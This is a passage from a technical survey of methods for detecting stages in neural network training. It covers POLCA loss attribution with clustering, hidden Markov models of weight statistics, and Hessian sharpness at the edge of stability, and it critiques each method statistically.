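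The effect of a single weight on the loss is noisy. In small image classifiers, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights with any effect lowered the loss at a typical step, and Lan and colleagues found that most weights alternated between lowering and raising it.

Kangaslahti and colleagues adapted the idea in POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It follows each token separately and uses a small set of directions instead of individual weights. Each direction can involve all the weights.

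To build the set, they start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature. At each checkpoint in a series, they project the directions already chosen out of the Hessian, then add the leading eigenvector of the result to the set. The weights often just oscillate along high-curvature directions, so the last step is to discard any direction along which the average loss rose between the first checkpoint and the last.

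The next step assigns part of each loss change to each direction. Let $b$ be a direction of unit length, $x$ a token with its context, and $\delta_t = \langle b,\ \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rangle$ the distance the weights moved along $b$ between two checkpoints. Then

$$\text{POLCA}(x, b; \theta_t) = \langle b,\ \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\delta_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_t(x,b)\,\delta_t^2,$$

where $\lambda_t(x,b)$ is the curvature of that token's loss along $b$. If the weights move by 0.1 along a direction in which the token's gradient is −3 and its curvature is 10, the first term gives −0.30 and the second +0.05, for a total of −0.25.

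The second term is needed because the method picks directions with high curvature. Computing the curvature separately for every token would take too much compute, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it. They scale the curvature of the average loss along $b$ by how much the token's gradient changed along $b$ relative to the average gradient.

Adding up these contributions gives the projected loss, a history of how movement along $b$ has affected the token since training began:

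$$L_b(x, \theta_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \text{POLCA}(x, b; \theta_i).$$

Each token then has one such curve for each direction. The curves account for the token's whole loss change only if nearly all the relevant weight movement is along the chosen directions.

Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster the curves separately for each direction, so a token that needs two skills can belong to one group along one direction and a different group along another. They first remove every token whose projected loss rose over the run. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, represents each curve as a point in a space with one dimension per checkpoint and finds dense regions of points. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, can find clusters of different density, and marks isolated points as outliers, which the researchers discard.

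The last part of the method is a test for whether a cluster contains a hidden breakthrough, a change that happens while the ordinary loss curve is flat. The method applies the acceleration rule of Chen and colleagues to the projected loss of every token in the cluster and averages the resulting training steps. If the average is later than a threshold $\tau$, after which the ordinary loss is nearly flat, the cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough.

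### Three-digit addition

The main test used a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps to add two three-digit numbers. This task is useful because the skills it requires are known. The model has to produce each digit of the answer and, in some positions, carry. In 257 + 168, for example, the units add up to 15, so the tens digit needs an extra 1. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked 1,250 sums, which have 5,000 output digits, and used 50 directions, one for every 200 steps.

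Clustering the ordinary loss histories mostly separated digits by position, because the model learns the positions at different times, but it did not separate digits with a carry from digits without one. In the table, purity is the share of the best carrying cluster's members that involve a carry. Recall is the share of all carrying tokens, excluding those that HDBSCAN marked as outliers, that fall in that cluster. The last column counts clusters with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000.

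| Histories that were clustered | Purity | Recall | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0% |
| LCA, on the 50 largest weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
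| POLCA, checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |

The purity of 0.514 for the ordinary loss is close to chance. With random operands, 45 per cent of tens digits and 49.5 per cent of hundreds digits need a carry, so a cluster formed without regard to carrying would have a purity of about 0.47. POLCA's 0.973 is the best purity among clusters from up to 50 directions, whereas the ordinary loss gives only one set of clusters. Luck in that larger search cannot explain the gap, because a random group of 150 tens and hundreds digits, the minimum cluster size in this experiment, would typically have a purity between 0.43 and 0.51, and the best of 100 such groups would usually stay below 0.6.

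A subtler problem is that Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned the method on this task. They picked the clustering settings that performed best on it, and chose the Hessian directions after trying several alternatives on it. The method would therefore probably score below 0.973 on a new task with known skills.

The rows with random and shuffled directions are the most informative. Random directions still give a purity of 0.902, so carrying is easy to find, with little need for the Hessian, once each token's history includes information about its gradient. The curvature term also adds little. But with random directions, hidden breakthroughs fall from 35.5 to 3.1 per cent of clusters, so the case for using the Hessian depends on this second measure.

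### Wikipedia text and its labels

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. The skills were not known in advance, so they labelled the clusters afterwards. A program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech, and for each of the four positions it found the smallest set of tags that covered 70 per cent of the cluster. A label counted as simple if it needed at most two tags. One example is the label for tokens that follow a punctuation mark. They then refined the labels by hand after reading each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre.

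Four of the 30 directions failed the test for an overall fall in loss, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster consisted of the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its projected loss moved in the opposite direction to that of a cluster of similar phrases that don't rename the noun, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

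The figure of 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the result of applying the same labelling procedure to random groups of tokens of the same size. Many groups of Wikipedia tokens may be describable by two tags, and each direction had several clusters in which to find such a group. The procedure also recognises only grammatical patterns in a window of four tokens, so it would miss a cluster that reflects factual knowledge or long-range copying.

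### Whether a shared history means a shared skill

Interpreting a cluster assumes that tokens whose losses fall together depend on the same skill. They may instead depend on two skills that the model happens to learn at the same time, which Kangaslahti and colleagues give as a reason to split the loss by direction. The tokens may also share some other property, such as rarity. According to *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, rare tokens are learned later than common ones, and tokens that need a long context are learned later than tokens that a few preceding words can predict. A cluster of tokens learned late may therefore consist mostly of rare words.

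The losses of tokens that share a skill may also fall at different times. For example, predicting a tens digit requires both single-digit addition and carrying, so its loss may not fall far until the model has learned both. Projecting onto separate directions helps only if each skill has its own direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a single eigenvector may mix several concepts, and they leave the choice of basis open.

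Intervening in training would give better evidence than timing. Chen and colleagues did this for BERT, adding a penalty that discouraged attention to grammatical neighbours. The later jump in grammatical accuracy then did not appear, which is stronger evidence that the jump depends on this attention than the order of the two breaks. A similar test for a cluster of tokens would be to train on extra examples of half its members and see whether the loss on the other half falls earlier. In a partial version of this test, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* gave more weight to texts whose tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, which made the validation loss fall 11 per cent faster from step 2,000 onwards. This shows that learning times are useful for choosing data, but not that tokens with the same learning time share a skill.

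Removing tokens before clustering creates a further difficulty. On average, Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped 2,361 of 5,000 tokens per direction in the arithmetic run and 6,656 of 12,600 in the Wikipedia run, because their projected loss had risen. This guarantees that the remaining curves end lower than they began. About half of a set of random walks with no trend would pass the same filter, and their average would slope downwards. The filter may also do much of the sorting before HDBSCAN runs. If movement along some direction lowers the loss on tokens that involve a carry and raises it on tokens that do not, discarding the second group leaves a pure set. Measuring the purity of the filtered tokens before clustering would show how much the clustering adds.

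The rule for hidden breakthroughs also needs a null comparison. On curves of pure noise, the acceleration rule is equally likely to return any step, so in a run of 10,000 steps a cluster of such curves would average about step 5,000 and count as a hidden breakthrough. A minority of tokens can also push the average past the threshold of 1,000. If 80 tokens change fastest at step 300 and 20 at step 5,000, the mean is 1,240.

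Random directions are a partial null, and their low rate of 3.1 per cent shows that the rule does not fire on everything. But they cannot measure the risk of false alarms along the Hessian directions, where noise is most likely to trigger the rule because the weights oscillate most along sharply curved directions. A closer test would keep the Hessian directions, replace the projected loss curves with a smooth null like the one for changepoint detectors, then repeat the filtering and clustering and reapply the rule. The published comparisons vary the kind of history and the set of directions, but none uses curves known to contain no breakthrough, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 35.5 per cent.

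## Hidden Markov models of training metrics

A hidden Markov model labels each checkpoint with a latent state, rather than following single tokens. It uses only statistics of the weights, so it needs no test set. Most later papers follow the version built by Hu and colleagues.

### States, transitions and emissions

Let $s_t$ be the hidden state of checkpoint $t$ and $z_t$ the vector of metrics computed from it. A hidden Markov model with $K$ states has a probability $\pi_k$ of starting in each state, a transition matrix $A$ whose entry $A_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from state $j$ to state $k$, and a mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ for the metrics in each state. The probability of a run and its labels together is

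$$p(z_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) = \pi_{s_1}\prod_{t=2}^{T} A_{s_{t-1}s_t}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{N}(z_t;\ \mu_{s_t}, \Sigma_{s_t}).$$

In a hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the current one. While the run stays in a state, its metrics scatter around a fixed mean, independently at each checkpoint.

The transition matrix makes labels tend to persist from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose one metric has mean 0 in state A and mean 3 in state B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the chance of switching at any checkpoint is 2 per cent. A reading of 1.8 is about 2.5 times as probable under B, but switching is 49 times less probable than staying, so a run that was in A keeps its label. If the next four readings are also 1.8, the five together are about 90 times as probable under B, and the best explanation is that the run entered B at the first of them. K-means, which ignores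 the order of checkpoints, would have assigned the first reading of 1.8 to B immediately.

The Baum-Welch algorithm estimates the parameters, starting from an initial guess. It computes the probability that each checkpoint belongs to each state, given the whole run. It then recomputes every mean and covariance as an average weighted by those probabilities and re-estimates the transition probabilities in the same way. These steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising. The algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so people usually run it from several initial guesses.

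### From weight statistics to a training map

Hu and colleagues used 14 metrics. Nine describe the distribution of the weights and biases: two norms, their ratio (a measure of sparsity), and the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases. The other five describe how the layers transform their inputs, using the trace and singular values of each weight matrix. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. Within each run, Hu and colleagues subtracted each metric's mean and divided by its standard deviation, estimated from at most the first 1,000 checkpoints.

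They trained each network with 40 random seeds, fitted the model to 80 per cent of the runs, and chose the number of states that minimised BIC on the rest. To draw the training map, they made each state a node and kept an edge only if at least one run had followed it. They labelled each edge with the three metrics for which a small change would most alter the log probability of the new state. A label might include, for example, a fall of 1.68 standard deviations in the weight norm.

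| Task | States, 14 metrics | States, weight norm only | Map | $R^2$ for convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | forked | 0.977 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | linear | 0.514 |
| Sparse parity | 6 | 13 | forked | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | linear | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 | forked | 0.905 |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | linear | 0.049 |

### Forked and linear maps

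In modular addition, every run started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Runs that went straight from 1 to 3 generalised soonest. Those that went through state 2 took longer, and the slowest of the three featured routes went through state 5 and then state 2. The routes differed mainly in how far the weight norm, a known marker of grokking, fell when runs left state 1. It fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fastest route. Runs with a smaller drop (0.59, to state 2) or a larger one (2.08, to state 5) generalised later.

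The results are similar on sparse parity, where the network has to find which three bits in a string of 40 determine the answer. Slow runs passed through an extra state, and their weight norm rose as they entered it. Fast runs skipped that state, and their weight norm fell.

All the CIFAR-100 runs followed a single path through five states, and the 40 runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shared a path through six. To test whether the task was responsible, Hu and colleagues removed two stabilising features from the CIFAR-100 network: batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The map then forked at its first state. From there, 29 runs moved to the fast state and converged in 3,530 steps on average, while 12 moved to a slow state and converged in 7,260. A single run can make both moves. Hu and colleagues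 also did the reverse for modular addition, adding layer normalisation and cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The network converged about 30 times faster, and the forks disappeared.

The experiments in both directions are the strongest part of the study. They show that the forks depend on the training recipe and that the map detects differences between seeds. In five public BERT runs, the map separated two runs from the other three by the path of their average weight, although the pretraining loss fell at about the same rate in all five.

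### Detour states

Hu and colleagues computed the share of checkpoints that each run spent in each state and used linear regression on these shares to predict convergence time, the step at which validation accuracy first passed a threshold. They call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and its regression coefficient is positive. By this test, the detours are states 2 and 5 in modular addition, the extra state in sparse parity, and the slow state in the destabilised CIFAR-100 network.

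The high $R^2$ values in the forked cases are less impressive than they look because the regression's inputs can already contain the convergence time. If a run stays in one state until it converges and in another afterwards, the share of time in the first state is proportional to the convergence time. Hu and colleagues say explicitly that they are not forecasting.

The sign of a coefficient is also unreliable. The shares sum to one, so in a regression with an intercept, adding the same constant to every coefficient and subtracting it from the intercept changes no prediction. Only differences between coefficients are meaningful. In the destabilised CIFAR-100 network all five coefficients are positive, so the sign excludes no state and selection depends entirely on the other condition. The conclusion for modular addition still holds, since the coefficients of states 2 and 5 (1.19 and 0.95)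 are well above that of state 3 (−0.20). Time spent in those states instead of state 3 is associated with later convergence, though this doesn't show that the states cause the delay.

### Why steady drift produces states

Runs that all drifted in the same way would not produce a fork in the map, so a fork needs an explanation. A linear map may reflect nothing more than steady drift. Each state has a fixed mean, so the model can only describe a steadily rising metric as a series of steps, much as a constant-level changepoint detector splits a ramp into segments.

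The number of steps in the staircase follows from BIC. Take one metric that rises in a straight line, without noise, over $n$ checkpoints, and standardise it. Cutting the line into $K$ equal pieces reduces the standard deviation within each piece from 1 to $1/K$, which raises the log-likelihood by $\ln K$ per checkpoint. A model with one metric and $K$ states has $K^2 + 2K - 1$ free parameters, so going from $K$ to $K+1$ states changes BIC by about

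$$-2n\ln\frac{K+1}{K} + (2K+3)\ln n,$$

plus a small charge for the extra transition. With 1,000 checkpoints, BIC is lowest at 11 states, evenly spaced, although nothing happens at any of the boundaries. Logging the same line at 10,000 checkpoints gives 32 states. Noise lowers these numbers, because no state can be narrower than the noise.

The CIFAR-100 results are consistent with smooth drift. Both norms rose at every transition, and BIC chose ten states when the model had only the weight norm to describe, compared with five when it had 14 metrics. Hu and colleagues count the larger number against the simpler model because more states are harder to interpret. But BIC may have chosen fewer states for the 14-metric model because it penalizes added parameters. If each state has a full covariance matrix, a sixth state adds 130 parameters with 14 metrics and 13 with one. The two models could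 therefore be dividing the same smooth path into different numbers of states.

The largest application so far leaves the same doubt. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, for a total of 50 runs including the originals, and fitted five-state models to their weight statistics. The maps were linear except for two seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. One can calculate how many thousand of the 143,000 training steps the four smaller sizes spent in each state from the mean steps reported for each transition.

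| Model size | First state | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 | 33 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| 31 million | 7 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 39 |
| 70 million | 6 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 49 |
| 160 million | 2 | 16 | 43 | 39 | 43 |

After an early boundary, the 14-million model's run divides into four almost equal parts. That is what the staircase looks like, and it makes the later boundaries poor candidates for events in learning. The short first state is more interesting, because equal division would have made it several times longer. (The prose of van der Wal and colleagues places two transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which their own table of transition steps does not support.)

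The two exceptional seeds are better evidence for the method. Both entered the third state early and left it by an unusual transition as the singular values of their weights spread out and then collapsed. Their loss spiked and their accuracy fell, but their paths through the map departed from the normal one long before their accuracy did. However, predicting final performance from a partial map took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which limits the method's practical use. The regression on ten seeds also needs careful interpretation. Its five shares give four free predictors, so unrelated numbers would produce an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average. Van der Wal and colleagues treat only the 410-million-parameter model's $R^2$ of 0.99 as predictive, and the two exceptional seeds account for most of the variation in that model's results.

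### Separating drift from stages

The most direct check is a drift null, which repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the number of states, on artificial metrics made in the same way as the smooth null for loss curves. If the null gives a linear map with as many states and an equally good held-out likelihood, the original map is not evidence of stages. Hu and colleagues' two baselines, k-means and the model of the weight norm alone, don't provide this test because they divide the same runs in other ways.

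The nearest published comparison concerns streams of data rather than training runs. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained separate classifiers on 35 successive periods of Reddit posts and 56 successive periods of business reviews, then fitted a hidden Markov model to each sequence of weights. Guan found 11 states for the posts and used 15 for the reviews. Macro F1, an average over classes that ranges from 0 to 1, was higher on periods in the same state as a classifier's training data than on periods in other states, by 0.109 for the posts and 0.018 for the reviews. Replacing the states with equal-sized blocks of consecutive periods reproduced 95 per cent of the first gap and 91 per cent of the second. Guan takes this to mean that a few large shifts dominate each stream and that any division into blocks catches them. Gradual drift would also explain the result, since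 blocks of any kind group neighbouring periods.

Guan also ran a sharper test that compared only pairs of periods equally far apart in time. For such pairs, a boundary would make no difference if the data drifted at a constant speed. The gap stayed positive, at 0.027 and 0.006, and was well beyond chance in permutation tests. So the boundaries carried some information beyond elapsed time, although drift at a varying speed could also produce such a gap. The study has a single author and has not been independently replicated.

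Another check uses the sojourn time, the time a run spends in a state before leaving. In a hidden Markov model, the sojourn time follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. The 14-million-parameter models left their second state after 33,000 steps on average. If they had left at random, the exit step would have varied between seeds by about 33,000 steps, but it varied by only 3,500. These runs were therefore not jumping between states at random. Either a drift at a fixed speed or a stage that ends on schedule could produce such regularity.

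The metrics' behavior within a state distinguishes those two cases better. A metric stays level throughout a true plateau, whereas in a drift it moves within each state by as much as the gap between that state's mean and the next. Regressing each metric on the time since the state began would show which description fits better, and it requires only the fitted labels. A stage defined more loosely as a stretch of steady change would look like a drift in this test, but a Gaussian state is the wrong model for such a stage.

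Agreement across seeds is weak evidence that the boundaries are real, because runs that drift along the same path at the same speed will change state at the same steps. A better test is to refit the model to only the first part of each run and check whether the boundaries move. For example, if a five-state model of a 100,000-step drift places boundaries at steps 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000, refitting it to the first 70,000 steps would move them to 14,000, 28,000, 42,000 and 56,000. A boundary marking an abrupt change in the weights at step 40,000 would stay there.

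Finally, one can compare state changes with transitions dated by an independent measurement. For grokking, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) dates memorisation to the first epoch at which training accuracy reaches 99 per cent and stays there for at least three checkpoints. It dates the end of grokking to when smoothed test accuracy reaches 95 per cent of its eventual maximum.

Hidden Markov models have a mixed record of matching known training stages. In the original modular-addition map, memorisation happens within state 1, so no state change marks it. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the model to a modular-addition run and obtained three states that roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence. This is encouraging because the input contained no losses, but the result covers only one run and does not include a localisation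 error.

Olsson's group saw induction heads form in a window that corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 of training for the Pythia models. The first boundary falls inside this window only for the 160-million-parameter model, at step 2,000, which is about when the learning rate finishes warming up to its peak. Van der Wal and colleagues concede that the early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal much about circuits, and that interventions in training may be necessary.

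### Later state models

Elgaar and Amiri (2026) extended the method to the order of the training data in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*. They trained Pythia models on the same texts, either in random order or sorted by one of three linguistic scores, such as the age at which people learn the words. They fitted a single five-state model to all the runs and found that the orderings shared a sequence of phases and differed mainly in the time spent in each. If the states are segments of a continuous drift, this means only that the weights moved in the same direction at different speeds. Elgaar and Amiri took the number of states from earlier work to allow comparison, so a phase peculiar to one ordering would have appeared only if the fit had assigned one of the five states to it.

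A more basic change is to give each state its own motion. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey of methods for brain recordings, describes switching linear dynamical systems, in which the system follows one linear rule until it changes regime. The simplest relative, an autoregressive hidden Markov model, applies the rule to the metrics themselves:

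$$z_t = B_{s_t} z_{t-1} + c_{s_t} + \text{noise}.$$

When $B$ is the identity matrix, a single state with velocity $c$ can describe a straight drift, so the earlier example needs one state instead of eleven. A state with $B$ smaller than the identity can also follow an exponential approach to a plateau. A power-law slowdown would still need several states, so a null model remains necessary. Hu and colleagues suggest the autoregressive version for future work.

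The simpler remedy is to subtract the trend first. *Dynamical Batching* (2026) does this in a study of networks that train on one class of examples at a time, in repeated cycles. To find the weights that switch from class to class, it removes a linear trend from each weight, because a network that merely drifted would otherwise appear to switch. Within a single cycle, however, this also removes any real class pattern that happens to be linear in time.

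Some recent methods use training regimes without a hidden Markov model. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) applies measures from brain-wave analysis to a network's layer activations and sorts training into four states after the fact. *Leap+Verify* (2026) detects regimes to speed up training. It predicts future weights only where the training path is regular enough, and checks each prediction before accepting it. These checks also provide an external test of the regime labels, because predictions made in a regime wrongly labeled regular will fail.

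## Curvature and gradient statistics

Curvature and gradient statistics describe the loss surface around a network's position in parameter space, which weight statistics describe. For plain gradient descent, theory predicts some of the boundaries that curvature and gradient statistics show, because it gives the curvature at which training should start to behave differently.

### The Hessian and how to estimate it

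Each eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the curvature of the loss along the matching eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, the sum of the eigenvalues is the trace, and the full list is the spectrum. A network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, so nobody writes it down. Estimates use the Hessian-vector product instead:

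$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla L(\theta)^{\top} v\big).$$

Software computes this by differentiating the gradient once more along $v$, for roughly the price of a few gradients.

Power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $H$, rescales it to unit length and repeats. Each product stretches the component along the sharpest direction the most. Take

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10.5 & 9.5 \\ 9.5 & 10.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

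whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. Starting from $v = (1, 0)$, the estimate $v^{\top}Hv$ is 10.5 at first, 19.95 after one product and 20.00 after two. Convergence is much slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, and power iteration may return a large negative eigenvalue instead if one exists. The Lanczos method keeps all the products computed so far and finds the best eigenvalue estimates in the space they span, so it needs fewer products and gives several leading eigenvalues at once.

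Computing the trace does not require eigenvectors. If each entry of $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen independently with equal probability, the average of $v^{\top}Hv$ is the trace. In the example, $(1, 1)$ gives 40 and $(1, -1)$ gives 2, so the trace is their average, 21. Averaging Lanczos runs from many random starting vectors gives an approximate histogram of the whole spectrum.

These methods work poorly on large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the iterative solvers can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products and may still fail to converge, and that the fast attention code in modern training systems often lacks second derivatives. Most studies therefore use networks of around 10 million parameters. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reports that the stability theory described below had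 been verified only on models of up to about 25 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues have since tracked critical sharpness, a proxy that takes less computation, in a model with 7 billion.

### The stability limit

Suppose the loss is quadratic, with curvature $a$ along some direction. At a distance $e$ from the minimum the gradient is $ae$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \eta a)\,e_t.$$

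The distance shrinks only if $|1 - \eta a| < 1$, which for positive curvature means $a < 2/\eta$. Above that limit, each step jumps over the minimum and lands further away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1, for which the learning rate must stay below 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error along the steep direction by −0.8, so it shrinks toward zero. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times as large, even though the error along the shallow direction is still shrinking.

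Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves the weights along a running average of past gradients $m$, with a memory set by $\beta_1$. It also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. These divisors form a diagonal matrix $P$, the preconditioner, and the curvature that matters for stability is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$. AdamW adds weight decay of strength $\gamma$. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets up the stability condition by holding $P$ fixed on a quadratic loss. Along the sharpest direction, the updates are

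$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\lambda w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\gamma)\,w_t - \eta\, m_{t+1}.$$

Exactly at the limit, the weight bounces between $w$ and $-w$ without growing or shrinking, and so does $m$. Substituting $m_{t+1} = -m_t$ into the first equation gives $m_{t+1} = \lambda w_t (1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$. Substituting this and $w_{t+1} = -w_t$ into the second gives

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

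which is the threshold that Kalra and colleagues state for Adam. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it comes to 37,998, against 38,000 with no weight decay.

In practice, Adam continually changes its preconditioner, so this limit is not guaranteed to apply. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues tested it in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) by training image classifiers on the full dataset at every step. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the preconditioned sharpness rose to about $38/\eta$ and stayed there, except at some extremely small learning rates, where it settled lower. The raw sharpness usually kept rising because the preconditioner adapted to the higher curvature. A detector could therefore find a plateau in the preconditioned sharpness but none in the raw sharpness from the same run.

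### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Sharpness often falls in the first steps of training and then climbs, a pattern Cohen and colleagues named progressive sharpening in 2021. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using full-batch gradient descent. With a learning rate too small to cause instability, sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief early dip. The rise is smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. In a larger image classifier trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

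With a larger learning rate $\eta$, the sharpness climbs until it reaches $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues call this crossing the break-even point, a term from earlier work by Jastrzębski and colleagues. The sharpness then hovers at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss still falls over long stretches but no longer at every step. This regime is called the edge of stability. At a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit is 200, the loss kept falling smoothly for about 215 steps after the crossing before it spiked, so a detector that uses only the loss would date the change later than one that uses the sharpness.

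*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains why training does not diverge. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In the simplified form that Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, use, without weight decay,

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right).$$

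Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ measures how strongly large bounces lower it. While $y$ is positive, the bounces grow. Once $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall. When $y$ turns negative, the bounces shrink and the cycle begins again. *Self-Stabilization* assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain its cause.

Weight decay can keep the sharpness below the predicted limit. Saether and colleagues trained a fully connected network with $\eta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, for which the formula gives a limit of 99.98, but the sharpness settled near 80. They attribute this to the shrinking of the weights, which lowers the sharpness directly. If this reduction exceeds $\alpha$, the sharpness never reaches the limit. The loss still rose at some steps and the sharpness still oscillated, as they do at the edge of stability.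 In convolutional networks, weight decay only damped the oscillations. A rule that requires the sharpness to reach $2/\eta$ would have missed the change in the fully connected network, so Saether and colleagues date the start of the regime by the first step at which the loss rises.

Stage boundaries are even harder to identify with small batches, because the sharpness does not level off at any fixed value. The choice of curvature statistic matters too. Kalra and colleagues also measured directional sharpness, the curvature along the step the optimiser is about to take. With full batches, it stayed nearly constant early in training and then jumped to the limit, while the largest eigenvalue climbed gradually. With small batches, both climbed gradually from the start.

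With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, sharpness typically drops near the end of training because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as the network becomes confident. Cohen and colleagues saw no such drop when they trained the same network with squared error. So a stage boundary detected at this drop doesn't necessarily mean the network learned a new skill.

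### Fisher information and the early sensitive period

The Fisher information matrix measures how much a small change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)\ \nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)^{\top}\big].$$

The trace of the Fisher information is the average squared length of the gradient when the labels come from the network's own predictions, so estimating it takes only first derivatives. Around 2018, Achille and colleagues trained networks on degraded data for part of a run and then switched to clean data. The networks could recover from damage done late in training but not from similar damage done early, and the researchers called the early window a critical learning period. They associated this period with a quick rise and subsequent fall in the trace, which began at the start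 of training.

The critical period is better supported than its link to the Fisher information, because the evidence for the period comes from an intervention and the evidence for the link is only a matter of timing. The Fisher information may also fall simply because the network becomes more confident. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability $p$ and a single weight on an input of 1, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A network may therefore lose Fisher information without losing any ability to learn. Growing confidence also lowers the sharpness under cross-entropy.

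In 2025, Zhou and colleagues found an early sensitive period using a different intervention. They trained two copies of a network with the same starting weights and the same batches, shifted one copy's weights by an amount of size $10^{-7}$ at step $t_0$, and compared the copies later. One of their measures was the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights, minus the average loss at its ends. In the image classifier VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if the shift came before about step 2,500 and the comparison came after it.

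They also compared checkpoints of a single run through the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the outputs on others. The kernel changed a great deal at first, then kept changing, but only within a narrow cone of directions. In ResNet-20, a second image classifier, this shift came between steps 100 and 500, close to where the perturbation test put it.

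With the common batch size of 128, step 2,500 falls in the seventh epoch, long before the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 80, so the schedule is an unlikely cause. The evidence covers only two architectures and one dataset. It shows when the training path becomes insensitive to small shifts, which may have little to do with when the network acquires a particular ability. The perturbation test also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate step needs its own continuation of the run.

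### Gradient norm, noise and alignment

Most training systems already log the length of the gradient. A rise in it can mean that the loss surface has become steeper or that the batches have become noisier, and two independent batches of equal size can tell these apart. If $g$ is the true gradient and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the batch gradients, then on average

$$g_A \cdot g_B = \|g\|^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\|g_A - g_B\|^2 = N,$$

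where $N$ is the noise power in one batch gradient. The average squared length that a system logs is $\|g\|^2 + N$. Among the earlier findings that Zhou and colleagues collect is one about the shape of this noise: the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance matrix rises early in training and then oscillates.

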